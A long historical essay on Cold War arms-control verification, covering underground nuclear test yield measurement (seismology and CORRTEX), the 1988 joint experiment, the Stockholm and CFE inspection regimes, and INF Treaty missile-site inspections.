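His argument about what inspectors could contribute was stronger, partly because his criticism exempted routine visits to declared sites, which later provided much of that contribution. Satellites could not watch a missile factory continuously or tell which departing vehicles carried treaty-limited missiles, so American estimates of Soviet production were uncertain. Observers at the factory gate provided an accurate count. Inspectors at a former SS-20 base used a neutron detector, which would not have worked from orbit, to distinguish a three-warhead SS-20 from a single-warhead SS-25. Satellites also could not read a missile's serial number or count the warheads under its nose cone.

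Inspectors depended on the lists. A team that finds nine missiles at a base learns little about compliance unless the host has already said how many should be there. Even without inspectors, a list can expose a launcher in the wrong place, as in the forest example. Krass was therefore probably right that lists should come first, but he underestimated how much routine inspection would add to them. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment still expected satellites and other NTM to remain the main American source of evidence about compliance.

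Krass also thought that inspection was paradoxical. A state has to trust its rival not to abuse the right to visit, so inspection would become possible only as it became less necessary. The INF Treaty does not fit this well, because American officials entered those negotiations expecting the Soviet Union to cheat. Woolf reports that they designed the monitoring rules they sought around the ways it might do so.

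## Measuring underground nuclear tests on site

Satellites and lists of sites could not measure the yield of an underground nuclear test, which is the energy it releases, expressed in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union estimated yields with distant seismographs, and they disputed the readings for years. By 1990 they had agreed to let each other's scientists run measuring cables down a hole about 11 metres from a nuclear explosive.

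### Two treaties with a 150-kiloton limit

By the early 1970s both governments had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, so they needed very large tests less. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), a memoir by one of the Soviet negotiators, the delegations wrote the text in about three weeks. They left the limit blank for Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to fill in at their July 1974 summit.

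The Soviet weapons ministry and military had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. This would have needed very strict monitoring, which Moscow would not accept. A single limit seemed easier to check. Ten years later, Timerbaev heard at an embassy reception that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had cut this to 200. Nixon was said to have then asked for 150 at the summit. The story is second-hand, but Timerbaev thought it fairly reliable.

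Each side would rely on its own instruments and on data exchanged with the other. The protocol required both governments to describe the boundaries and geology of their test sites. They also had to give the yield, time, depth and location of two explosions in each geologically distinct area, so that the other side could calibrate its seismographs.

The treaty did not cover explosions for civilian purposes. The Soviet Union set off 124 of these between 1965 and 1988, for purposes such as creating underground gas stores and experimenting with digging canals. The United States stopped after 27, the last in 1973. A device for digging a canal is essentially the same as a weapon, so a state could test weapons while claiming to do engineering work. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 therefore set the same 150-kiloton limit for each explosion outside the test sites. A group of explosions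 set off no more than five seconds apart could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could measure each one.

Distant seismographs might not tell apart the explosions in a group, and engineers set off these explosions in places where seismologists had no earlier tests to compare them with. The protocol to the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* therefore admitted foreign observers to any group explosion above 150 kilotons. Observers could also attend explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons if both sides agreed that it was useful.

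If Soviet engineers planned to dig a canal with four 100-kiloton charges, up to 11 Americans could arrive 20 days before the engineers began lowering the charges. They could examine the rock, time the shock wave from each charge and stay for five days after it was safe to return. They could not look inside the canisters or see any information about the design of the explosives.

The host also needed protection against hidden spying equipment, so the observers had to bring two identical sets of instruments in sealed containers. The host chose one set for the measurement and could examine the other for up to 30 days. The host therefore had an even chance of examining a bugged set if the observers had hidden a listening device in one, and was certain to do so if they had hidden devices in both.

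The Soviet Union thus accepted foreign observers in principle 11 years before the INF Treaty. It conceded little, because Soviet engineers could avoid observers by keeping their explosions small, and most were small anyway. The 1976 treaty did not take effect until December 1990, and the last Soviet civilian explosion was in 1988, so the right to send observers came into force too late to be used.

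### Why the same explosion looks bigger in hard rock

Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from its magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the ground motion it causes. The usual formula is m = a + b log₁₀(Y), where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant b is the increase in magnitude for a tenfold increase in yield, for example 0.75. Less than 5 per cent of the explosion's energy usually goes into seismic waves. The constant a varies from place to place because how much of this energy reaches a distant station depends on the rock around the explosive and on the deeper rock that the waves cross.

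The hard rock at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, produced stronger signals than the rock at the American site in Nevada. Suppose a test's magnitude is a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and a is 4.10 in Nevada and 4.45 at Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons then has a magnitude of about 6.08, but an analyst who applies the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 440 kilotons. The Nevada formula overestimates every yield at Semipalatinsk by the same factor of about 2.9, so a test of only 51 kilotons would seem to have reached the limit.

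Random errors come on top of this bias. In *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, the physicist Lamb (1988) cites the State Department's estimate that the American method was uncertain by a factor of two. For a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 out of 100 estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Large violations would be hard to hide, because a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and two such tests would have only one chance in 1,600 of both appearing legal. But if the Soviets had tested repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the estimates would have exceeded it even without any bias. Averaging many tests would reduce the random errors but not the bias, which is the same each time.

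American suspicions of Soviet cheating rested largely on such estimates. Between 1976 and January 1985 the United States sent Moscow 13 inquiries about tests that might have exceeded the limit, and the Soviet Union sent Washington eight. Timerbaev attributes many of these inquiries to differences in geology. If the bias was as large as in the example, a Soviet test that the Americans estimated at 300 kilotons would actually have been about 100. Geology explains the Soviet inquiries less well, because analysts who applied a formula from Semipalatinsk to Nevada would have underestimated American tests.

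Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

### Why ratification stalled

The 1974 protocol called for the two governments to exchange the data that would have reduced the bias, but only when they exchanged instruments of ratification. American critics opposed ratification because the yield estimates were too uncertain, and that uncertainty persisted partly because the treaty was unratified. The two sides had agreed that they could share the data earlier, but this did not settle the dispute.

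Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields for the explosions that international bulletins had reported from 1965 to 1988 at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. Sykes, of Columbia University, recalculated the magnitudes of Soviet tests and compared them with explosions of announced yield elsewhere, in hard rock or below the water table. Such comparisons let seismologists estimate the Soviet value of a without visiting the site.

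The American standard also changed. Earlier administrations had considered distant seismographs precise enough, according to Lamb, but Reagan's did not think they allowed "effective verification". Seven of the 13 inquiries date from 1976 to 1980, before he took office, so the main change in the 1980s was how much uncertainty Washington would accept.

Judging by Lamb's account, better seismology could have satisfied a moderate critic. He reports that the best methods using stations outside the Soviet Union would be uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration at the Soviet site, and 1.3 with it. At 1.3, nearly all estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. The Reagan administration instead wanted to measure the explosion at close range, and from 1983 it pressed Moscow to accept this as routine.

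### Timing the shock wave

For a few thousandths of a second after an underground explosion, the shock wave is strong enough to make the rock around it behave like a fluid. Methods that measure the explosion during this stage are called hydrodynamic. The larger the explosion, the faster the shock wave travels at a given distance from it.

The American technique, CORRTEX, uses a cable to measure the speed of the explosion's shock wave. Engineers lower the cable into a hole next to the one that holds the explosive, then fill the hole. Instruments on the surface send electrical pulses down the cable, and the pulses reflect from its far end. As the shock wave expands, it crushes the cable and shortens the intact part, so each echo returns a little sooner. The timing of each echo shows how far the shock wave has crushed the cable, and a series of echoes gives its speed.

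Lamb gives a simplified model for converting the speed of the shock wave into yield. At a distance R from the explosion, the speed is D = A × (1 + (R₀/R)^1.5). In granite, A is 2.8 kilometres per second. R₀ grows with the cube root of the yield and is about 20 metres for 150 kilotons. At 15 metres from an explosion of that size, the shock wave moves at about 7.1 kilometres per second. Doubling the yield to 300 kilotons raises the speed by 25 per cent, to about 8.9 kilometres per second.

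The yield estimate also depends on the rock. In wet tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, A is 1.45 and R₀ is 37 metres for 150 kilotons. At 30 metres, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion travels at 3.4 kilometres per second in wet tuff and 4.3 in granite. On this model, an analyst who measured 3.4 kilometres per second and wrongly assumed granite would estimate only about 26 kilotons. Real analysts would use more detailed models and readings at many distances, but they would still need samples of the rock. Lamb therefore rejected claims in congressional hearings that the method was free of bias or more "direct" than seismology.

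He also described CORRTEX as more intrusive than seismographs, since inspectors have to reach the test site and control some of the conditions there. It was still less revealing than radiochemical analysis, which estimates yield from the atoms the explosion leaves behind. That analysis can also disclose a weapon's design, so treaty negotiators did not usually consider it. CORRTEX could not help verify a complete ban on testing, because inspectors must know where an explosion will take place before they can install the cable.

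### The 1988 experiment at both test sites

After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet Union became more willing to admit foreigners. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats with the test treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, they decided to settle the disagreement by experiment. Each country would explode one nuclear device at its own site, and both would measure the yield there so that experts could compare the methods. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the plan at their Washington summit in December 1987, and their foreign ministers signed a detailed agreement in May 1988.

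The first test, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan said that scientists, technicians and observers from each country would attend the other's test and discuss the results. The second test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes a photograph from the site that shows specialists from both countries beside the test container before it went into the ground.

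On the day of the second test, Reagan announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive", and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). His statement is weak evidence of CORRTEX's accuracy, since he was promoting his government's preferred method only hours after the explosion. The experiment was better evidence that access could work, because each side had brought instruments to the other's most secret test site and both governments were willing to continue.

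The agreement limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, but Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team and later became Russia's atomic energy minister, said in a 2005 newspaper interview that the Nevada test had reached 180. Timerbaev repeats the figure and adds that the Americans asked the Soviets to keep quiet about it. This is the Soviet side's account, given 17 years after the test. If it is right, the United States exceeded the limit by 20 per cent in a test meant to show how to enforce it, probably because its designers had misjudged the yield.

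### The 1990 protocols

On 1 June 1990 the two governments signed new protocols to both treaties. The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) based the other side's rights on the yield the host planned, as the table shows.

| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kilotons | Time the shock wave, record the test at three seismic stations in the host country, or both; inspect the site if it does not time the shock wave |
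| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | Inspect the site, take rock samples and watch the host lower the explosive and seal the hole |
| 35 kilotons or less | No measurement on site, except under the yearly quota |

The yearly quota guaranteed each side some practice. If the host held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five calendar years, the other side could time the shock wave at two of the host's largest planned tests that year. After the fifth year, the minimum fell to one test a year. These measurements also helped each side calibrate its seismographs for the other tests.

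Since the host declared the planned yield, it could in theory announce 50 kilotons and detonate 160. Calibrated seismographs made this risky because, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 50-kiloton test would rarely look larger than 65 kilotons, and a 160-kiloton test would rarely look smaller than 123.

A monitored test took more than six months to arrange. The host had to announce it at least 200 days ahead, giving the location, the type of rock and whether the planned yield exceeded 35 or 50 kilotons. The other side had 20 days to say what it wanted to measure. If it chose to time the shock wave, the host then had to supply, at least 120 days before the test, details of the geology and the dimensions of the hole and canisters.

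The host drilled the extra hole for the cables, normally 11 metres from the one for the explosive. The visitors could bring up to six sensing cables for each hole, along with recorders and instruments for surveying the hole. They could take home rock samples from ten depths. For a standard test, no more than 35 visitors could be on site for this work at any time.

Several rules protected the design of the weapon. The visitors could measure the outside of the canister but not open it, and the host's staff took the photographs the visitors requested. Because cables so near a nuclear explosion might pick up signals from the weapon itself, the host supplied an "anti-intrusiveness device" for each cable, approved by both sides, which blocked any signal unrelated to the shock wave. Such a device can cut the connection during the first moments of the explosion and restore it before the shock wave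 arrives. The nuclear reaction heats the weapon to millions of degrees within about a microsecond, but on Lamb's model the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion needs about half a millisecond to cross 11 metres of granite.

The protocol also tightened the 1976 rule on duplicate equipment. The visitors again had to bring two sets, but the host now shuffled the sensing cables from both, divided them into two new sets, and picked one to use and the other to inspect. If the visitors had tampered with three of 12 cables, the chance that all three would escape inspection was only one in 11. After the test, the visitors made two copies of the data, and the host chose which one to keep.

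According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States did little research on inspection equipment, except for measuring nuclear explosions. In 1990 the Department of Energy spent about $75 million on monitoring nuclear tests, more than half of its verification research budget. Negotiators could therefore use a tested method instead of ordering a new one at short notice.

President George H. W. Bush's administration sent both treaties to the Senate on 28 June 1990, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*. The Senate approved the test ban by 98 votes to none (The Reagan Vision, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*), and both treaties took effect on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the 1988 experiments with bringing about ratification. The experiments clearly helped, but they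 were possible only because Moscow had become willing to admit American scientists.

The rights to measure took effect 200 days later, in June 1991. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October 1990, so the United States never measured a Soviet test under the rules it had long sought.

### If the United States resumes testing

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The 1974 treaty restricts only explosions, so the tests Wright described would not breach it or give Russia any right to attend.

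The old rules would apply again if the United States or Russia resumed explosive testing. The treaty renews every five years unless one side gives at least six months' notice. If neither government did so by June 2025, it renewed in December 2025 and runs until December 2030. Each year, Russian scientists could time the shock wave from at least one of the largest American tests, even if all of them were below 35 kilotons, and Americans would have the same right at Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya.

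The 200 days' notice would also apply to such a test, so if counted from Trump's announcement, it would have ruled out a monitored explosion before the middle of May 2026. Either government can withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A government that had not yet announced a test could therefore leave the treaty slightly sooner than it could hold a monitored explosion under it.

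## Inspecting conventional forces in Europe

In September 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in Stockholm to let foreign officers inspect its army. 35 states had negotiated there for more than two and a half years on ways to make military exercises in Europe less alarming to neighbouring countries, since an army preparing to attack looks much like an army in training. In 1990, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) went further and limited the weapons themselves.

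### The Stockholm rules

At Helsinki in 1975, the same group of states had agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice to 42 days. Amphibious landings and parachute drops required notice if they involved at least 3,000 troops. The rules covered Europe as far east as the Urals, so they applied on Soviet territory but affected U.S. forces only in Europe.

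A state holding an exercise with at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 in an amphibious landing or parachute drop, had to invite two observers from each of the other states. By 15 November each year, every state also had to send the others a calendar of its exercises for the next year. It could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it, and it had to announce any exercise with more than 75,000 troops a year before that calendar was due.

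Observers saw what their hosts showed them, and the hosts could examine their binoculars. Inspectors had stronger rights. Any state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The host had to agree within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. The request had to include reasons, but the host could not delay the visit by disputing them. The team of up to four could split into two groups and travel by land, air or both. They brought their own maps and cameras, and had to finish within 48 hours of reaching the area.

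No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. In an annex, the participants promised not to use their alliances to get around the system, apparently to stop a host's allies from using up its three inspections. Inspectors had no right to enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft. The host could close other sensitive areas, but it had to keep them as small as possible and could not use them to block an inspection.

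Suppose a satellite photographs an unannounced exercise of 14,000 troops, and another government requests an inspection at noon on Monday. The host must reply by noon on Tuesday and admit the inspectors by midnight that day. By then it could have sent 2,000 men back to barracks, and the inspectors would struggle to prove that the exercise had ever crossed the notification threshold. It could not send 60,000 men back in that time. The inspections were therefore much better at exposing a force large enough to attack than at checking whether an exercise had slightly exceeded the threshold.

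The rules were weaker for exercises held without warning to the troops involved. The host could announce such an exercise as it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Because the thresholds applied to activities under a single command, a state could also try to avoid them by presenting one large exercise as several smaller ones.

The document was politically binding but was not a treaty. In a hearing printed as the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator, said he expected that if one state violated it, others would treat some of their own obligations as suspended.

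### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

For much of the conference, the Soviet Union preferred broad declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO wanted practical measures, including inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, but the Soviet position did not change at once. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, argues that Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West but had no concrete plan, while his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, continued the old policy.

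Gromyko's successor, Eduard Shevardnadze, had no diplomatic experience and relied more on his colleagues' advice, which gave Soviet negotiators in Stockholm more freedom. The General Staff, which ran the armed forces, and the KGB opposed inspection. Hotta describes a "quiet war" between the General Staff and the Foreign Ministry that made Soviet policy erratic. In Hotta's account, Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the negotiator in Stockholm together overcame this opposition.

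Gorbachev had already weakened the military's political position. According to *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an American intelligence assessment, he kept senior officers out of his predecessor's funeral. He also made the defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, only a candidate member of the Politburo, the party's ruling body, although the previous two ministers had been full members.

On 19 August 1986 the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, said publicly that Moscow could accept on-site inspection. The State Department welcomed this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then came to Stockholm. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* reported that no one in his post had ever visited a Western country. He offered two inspections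 a year, using Soviet aircraft that would not fly over restricted military areas.

His conditions suggest that the military could tolerate foreigners counting tanks in a field, but most wanted to control how they got there and what else they flew over. Soviet negotiators also refused to name the divisions taking part in exercises, although Western states had done so since 1975.

The choice of inspection aircraft caused the most trouble. NATO feared that a host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), and proposed using planes from neutral countries. With 11 days left in the talks, Moscow recalled Grinevsky and his military adviser, General Viktor Tatarnikov. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks* reported that Western diplomats expected them to return with concessions, but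 delegates from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, said Moscow had gone as far as it could.

On 17 September, two days before the conference ended, the New York Times reported that Washington was prepared to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry thought the leak hurt his position but was probably not the reason he failed to get neutral planes, because the Soviets already seemed to be waiting for time to run out.

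Under the final text, the two states would choose the aircraft by agreement, so the host could refuse any but its own. As a safeguard, inspectors could choose the route, speed and altitude, and ask to leave the planned route for a closer look. One of them could check the navigation instruments at any time, so the crew could not easily fly the team over the wrong area. Akhromeyev got most of what he wanted on aircraft and restricted areas, but had to accept three inspections a year instead of two.

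Hotta rejects the idea that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was decisive. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that Moscow had given up very little security in exchange for a better image. This explains why Moscow could make the concession at little risk, but earlier Soviet leaders had refused a similar bargain. Barry credited the unity of the NATO allies, which probably helped to shape the terms. It explains the timing less convincingly, since the allies had presented a common proposal in January 1984, more than two years before Moscow accepted inspection.

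The change of leadership fits the timing better. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how Gorbachev used his power over appointments to promote people with new ideas. It also shows that the military was not simply hostile to arms control. Akhromeyev's staff had drafted the plan to abolish nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986, partly because it would have preserved the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev thought adopting the plan had trapped the generals into supporting deep cuts. Sending Akhromeyev to Stockholm may have worked similarly, since the General Staff could not easily disown an offer its chief had made in public.

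Lundin writes in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute that the military in several countries strongly resisted inspection. American officials later had second thoughts about it when Moscow offered much wider access in the INF talks.

### The first inspections

The rules took effect on 1 January 1987, and in late August American officers made the first inspection, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk. By then Gorbachev had replaced his defence minister, Sokolov. In May a young West German, Mathias Rust, had flown a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss commanders who opposed him.

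The exercise involved 16,500 troops, 500 fewer than the number at which Moscow had to invite observers, so the Americans had no right to see it without an inspection. It was a modest test of the system because the exercise was of a size that the rules allowed, not a secret concentration of troops, but it showed that the Soviet army would admit inspectors within the 36-hour deadline.

The rules also covered troops stationed abroad. From 12 to 14 August 1988, four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German units in East Germany. The inspection let West Germany check the forces it had most reason to fear without relying on American satellites.

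### Limits on weapons under the CFE Treaty

NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances in five categories of weapons: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet Union had to destroy far more weapons than any other country.

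Every year each state told the others how many of these weapons it had and where its units kept them. Inspectors could then visit a declared site and compare the weapons there with the list. The host could not refuse, but it only had to accept a limited number of visits, in proportion to the units and facilities it had declared.

Suppose a state declares 200 units and has to accept visits to 15 per cent of them each year. Its quota is 30 visits, shared among the states on the other side. If three units have more tanks than declared, inspectors who choose 30 different units at random have a 39 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the three. If ten units have extra tanks, the chance rises to 81 per cent. If the state later cuts its army to 120 units, its quota falls to 18.

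Random visits to declared units could not find tanks hidden elsewhere, so the CFE Treaty also provided for challenge inspections of other areas, which the host could refuse. The Stockholm rule was stricter in allowing no refusal, but it kept inspectors out of military installations. CFE inspectors had a firm right to enter the places that mattered most for the count and a weaker right everywhere else. As with the INF lists, satellites might also spot weapons outside the declared sites.

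Inspectors also watched the destruction of surplus weapons, though they seldom stayed for all of it. According to Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, a team usually recorded the tanks' serial numbers before the work began and returned later to check them on the dismantled pieces, so inspectors did not have to stay at the site for weeks.

### What the inspections cost

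The treaty took effect in the summer of 1992, and Krass called monitoring it "surprisingly inexpensive" for the United States. The Congressional Budget Office had expected annual costs of $25 million to $100 million, plus one-off costs of $105 million to $780 million. Federal auditors at the General Accounting Office found that the United States spent $60.2 million in fiscal year 1992 and $38.5 million in 1993, and projected $36.2 million for 1994. These sums included the cost of destroying American weapons. Inspecting other countries' forces and escorting foreign inspectors accounted for only about $10.4 million of the 1994 projection.

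Several features of the treaty kept costs low. Foreign inspectors visited American bases only in Europe, and the United States made only some of NATO's inspections, often in joint teams with its allies. Counting tanks required no special equipment or scientists. However, the figures exclude the salaries of military inspectors, on the grounds that the army would have paid them anyway. They also give little indication of the cost to poorer states such as Russia, which had more weapons to destroy.

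Krass judged the treaty well worth its cost. The United States was saving $10 billion to $14 billion a year by withdrawing 100,000 to 150,000 troops from Europe, though he acknowledged that it could have brought many of them home without a treaty. The Soviet threat to Western Europe had nearly disappeared by then, so the inspections confirmed a peace that already existed. They were probably more valuable to smaller states because, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, many countries had no satellites of their own and needed another way to check that their neighbours were complying.

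### The end of the CFE Treaty

The treaty set ceilings for two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO. In 1999 the parties agreed on an adapted version with limits for each country. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia considered the withdrawals a separate issue and objected to NATO's expansion and to American plans for missile defences in Europe.

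In 2007 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and that December Russia stopped supplying data and receiving inspectors. NATO members kept sending Russia their own data until 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members responded by suspending the treaty among themselves. Perkovich's *No Losers* lists the treaty among the abandoned agreements that had made East-West relations more predictable. Inspections in Russia had ended 16 years before it withdrew, so the withdrawal removed a legal obligation more than any actual access. New START similarly lost its inspections before it expired.

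The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm Document, was independent of the CFE Treaty. According to the OSCE Yearbook (1997), states adopted it in 1990 and expanded it in 1992. They revised it several times afterwards. Like its predecessor, it is only politically binding, so a government can stop cooperating without formally withdrawing. It also kept the exemption for exercises held without warning to the troops involved, which Russia used for very large snap exercises in the 2010s.

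In the winter of 2021–22, Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and described their movements as exercises. The Vienna Document let other governments question the build-up but gave them no way to stop it. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the right to inspect its forces under the document remained but had little practical effect.

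## The INF Treaty and the first inspections of missile sites

The Stockholm rules let foreign officers watch an army in the field but kept them out of its bases. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which opened missile bases to inspection. Each side could inspect the places where the other stored, repaired or deployed one class of missile, and could keep a permanent team outside one of the other's factories.

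### A ban instead of a ceiling

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether ballistic or cruise, nuclear or conventional. Each side had to destroy its missiles and their launchers, within 18 months for those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and within three years for the rest. Neither side could produce or flight-test such missiles again.

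At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the two leaders had discussed a ceiling instead. Each side would have kept missiles carrying 100 warheads, all outside Europe. The Soviet Union could then have kept 33 of its three-warhead SS-20s, along with the crews, depots and test flights to support them. An American analyst who saw an SS-20 on a Siberian road would have had to work out whether it was one of the 33 allowed or an extra missile.

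In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the last 100 warheads. From June 1991, keeping an SS-20 anywhere, test-flying one or practising with a launcher would violate the treaty. A hidden missile would lose military value over time, because nobody could fly one to check that the type still worked.

A ban is simpler to check only if the other side can tell the banned weapon from the legal ones. The treaty allowed the intercontinental SS-25, which closely resembled the banned SS-20. It also allowed cruise missiles similar to the banned ones if they flew less than 500 kilometres or were meant for ships or aircraft. Both kinds of weapon led to serious disputes.

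### The American retreat of 1987

Around the time of the Reykjavik summit, Moscow accepted on-site verification in principle, according to a State Department narrative republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). In March 1987 the United States presented a draft treaty that would have let inspectors visit unlisted sites at short notice, an idea American officials summed up as "anywhere, anytime".

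Some of the officials who supported this demand probably expected the Soviets to refuse it, as they had refused much less for 40 years. But the Soviets agreed and insisted that the same rules apply to the United States. Soviet inspectors could then have asked to enter American weapons plants, the offices of private contractors and intelligence sites that had nothing to do with the treaty. The contractors also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches, whereas Soviet missile factories belonged to the state.

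In August 1987 the United States withdrew the demand. Officials argued that a complete ban needed less inspection than a ceiling. This was partly true, but a ban does not help inspectors find missiles in undeclared warehouses, where a cheater would hide them. The timing also suggests that Soviet acceptance of the demand mattered more than this argument, since US officials had defended the demand while they expected it to burden mainly the Soviet Union.

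Worry about Soviet visitors also shaped the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States set up in January 1988 to carry out the inspections. According to Harahan (2019), in the official history *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, planners placed it in the Defense Department partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff were concerned about Soviet inspectors on American bases. The head of the FBI chose the new agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Even so, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, and Paul Nitze told senators that some form of "anytime, anywhere" inspection might be part of the next treaty, on long-range weapons.

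### Five kinds of inspection

The INF Treaty limited inspectors to listed sites. The Soviet side had 130 such sites, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the American side had 31, including some in five West European countries.

| Type | When | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Counted the missiles, launchers and equipment at listed sites |
| Elimination | July 1988 to May 1991 | Watched the destruction of missiles and launchers |
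| Close-out | Within 60 days of the date on which a site was due to close | Confirmed that missile activity there had stopped |
| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | Searched a current or former site that they named only after landing |
| Portal monitoring | Continuously, for up to 13 years | Checked what left one factory on each side |

The baseline inspections checked the lists that the two governments had exchanged. Teams of ten had 24 hours at each site to compare what was there with what the host had declared. One American team also measured each type of Soviet missile, and every later team used those measurements as the standard.

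The elimination inspections were the most public. At an army plant in Texas in September 1988, Vice President George Bush and almost a hundred journalists watched workers bolt two Pershing IA missile stages to stands and fire the motors until they burned out. A crew then crushed the empty casings. Elsewhere the Americans cut up cruise missiles and the Soviets blew up SS-20s. During the first six months, the treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviets launched 72. Each side could remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems first, so the inspectors verified the destruction of the missiles but not the warheads.

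A Pershing II carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so equal numbers of missiles would have left the Soviets with more warheads during the last months of the elimination period. The treaty therefore set an intermediate limit. After 29 months, each side's deployed launchers could carry no more than 171 warheads in total, which meant at most 57 SS-20 launchers.

### One short-notice inspection, hour by hour

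The table shows how an American inspection of a former SS-20 base in the western Soviet Union would proceed. It is based on Harahan's timeline and the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's inspection protocol.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 06:00 | Washington tells Moscow that a team is coming, who is on it and when it will name a site |
| Monday, 22:00 | The team lands in Moscow, at least 16 hours after the message, and Soviet escorts examine its equipment |
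| Tuesday, 02:00 | The team leader names the site, at least four and at most 24 hours after landing |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | Deadline for the Soviets to deliver the team to the site, nine hours after hearing its name |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | Briefings end and the inspection begins |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | The inspection ends, unless the escorts agree to extend it by up to eight hours |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | Both sides sign the report, and each keeps a copy |

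When inspectors arrive, their escorts tell them how many treaty items are on the site and give them a diagram showing where the items are. The inspectors can post people at the exits and patrol the boundary. No vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, launcher or related equipment can leave until the inspectors have checked it. They can look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold the smallest banned item, but not inside smaller ones.

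The inspectors carried tape measures, scales, torches, a radiation detector and Polaroid cameras, but only their escorts could take photographs. If something looked wrong, the inspectors asked for an explanation, and if the answer did not satisfy them, the escorts photographed the object for the report. Soviet inspectors in Arizona once noticed that some American cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's official photographs, and they asked about the difference without accusing anyone. Questions that the inspectors and escorts could not settle on site went to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva.

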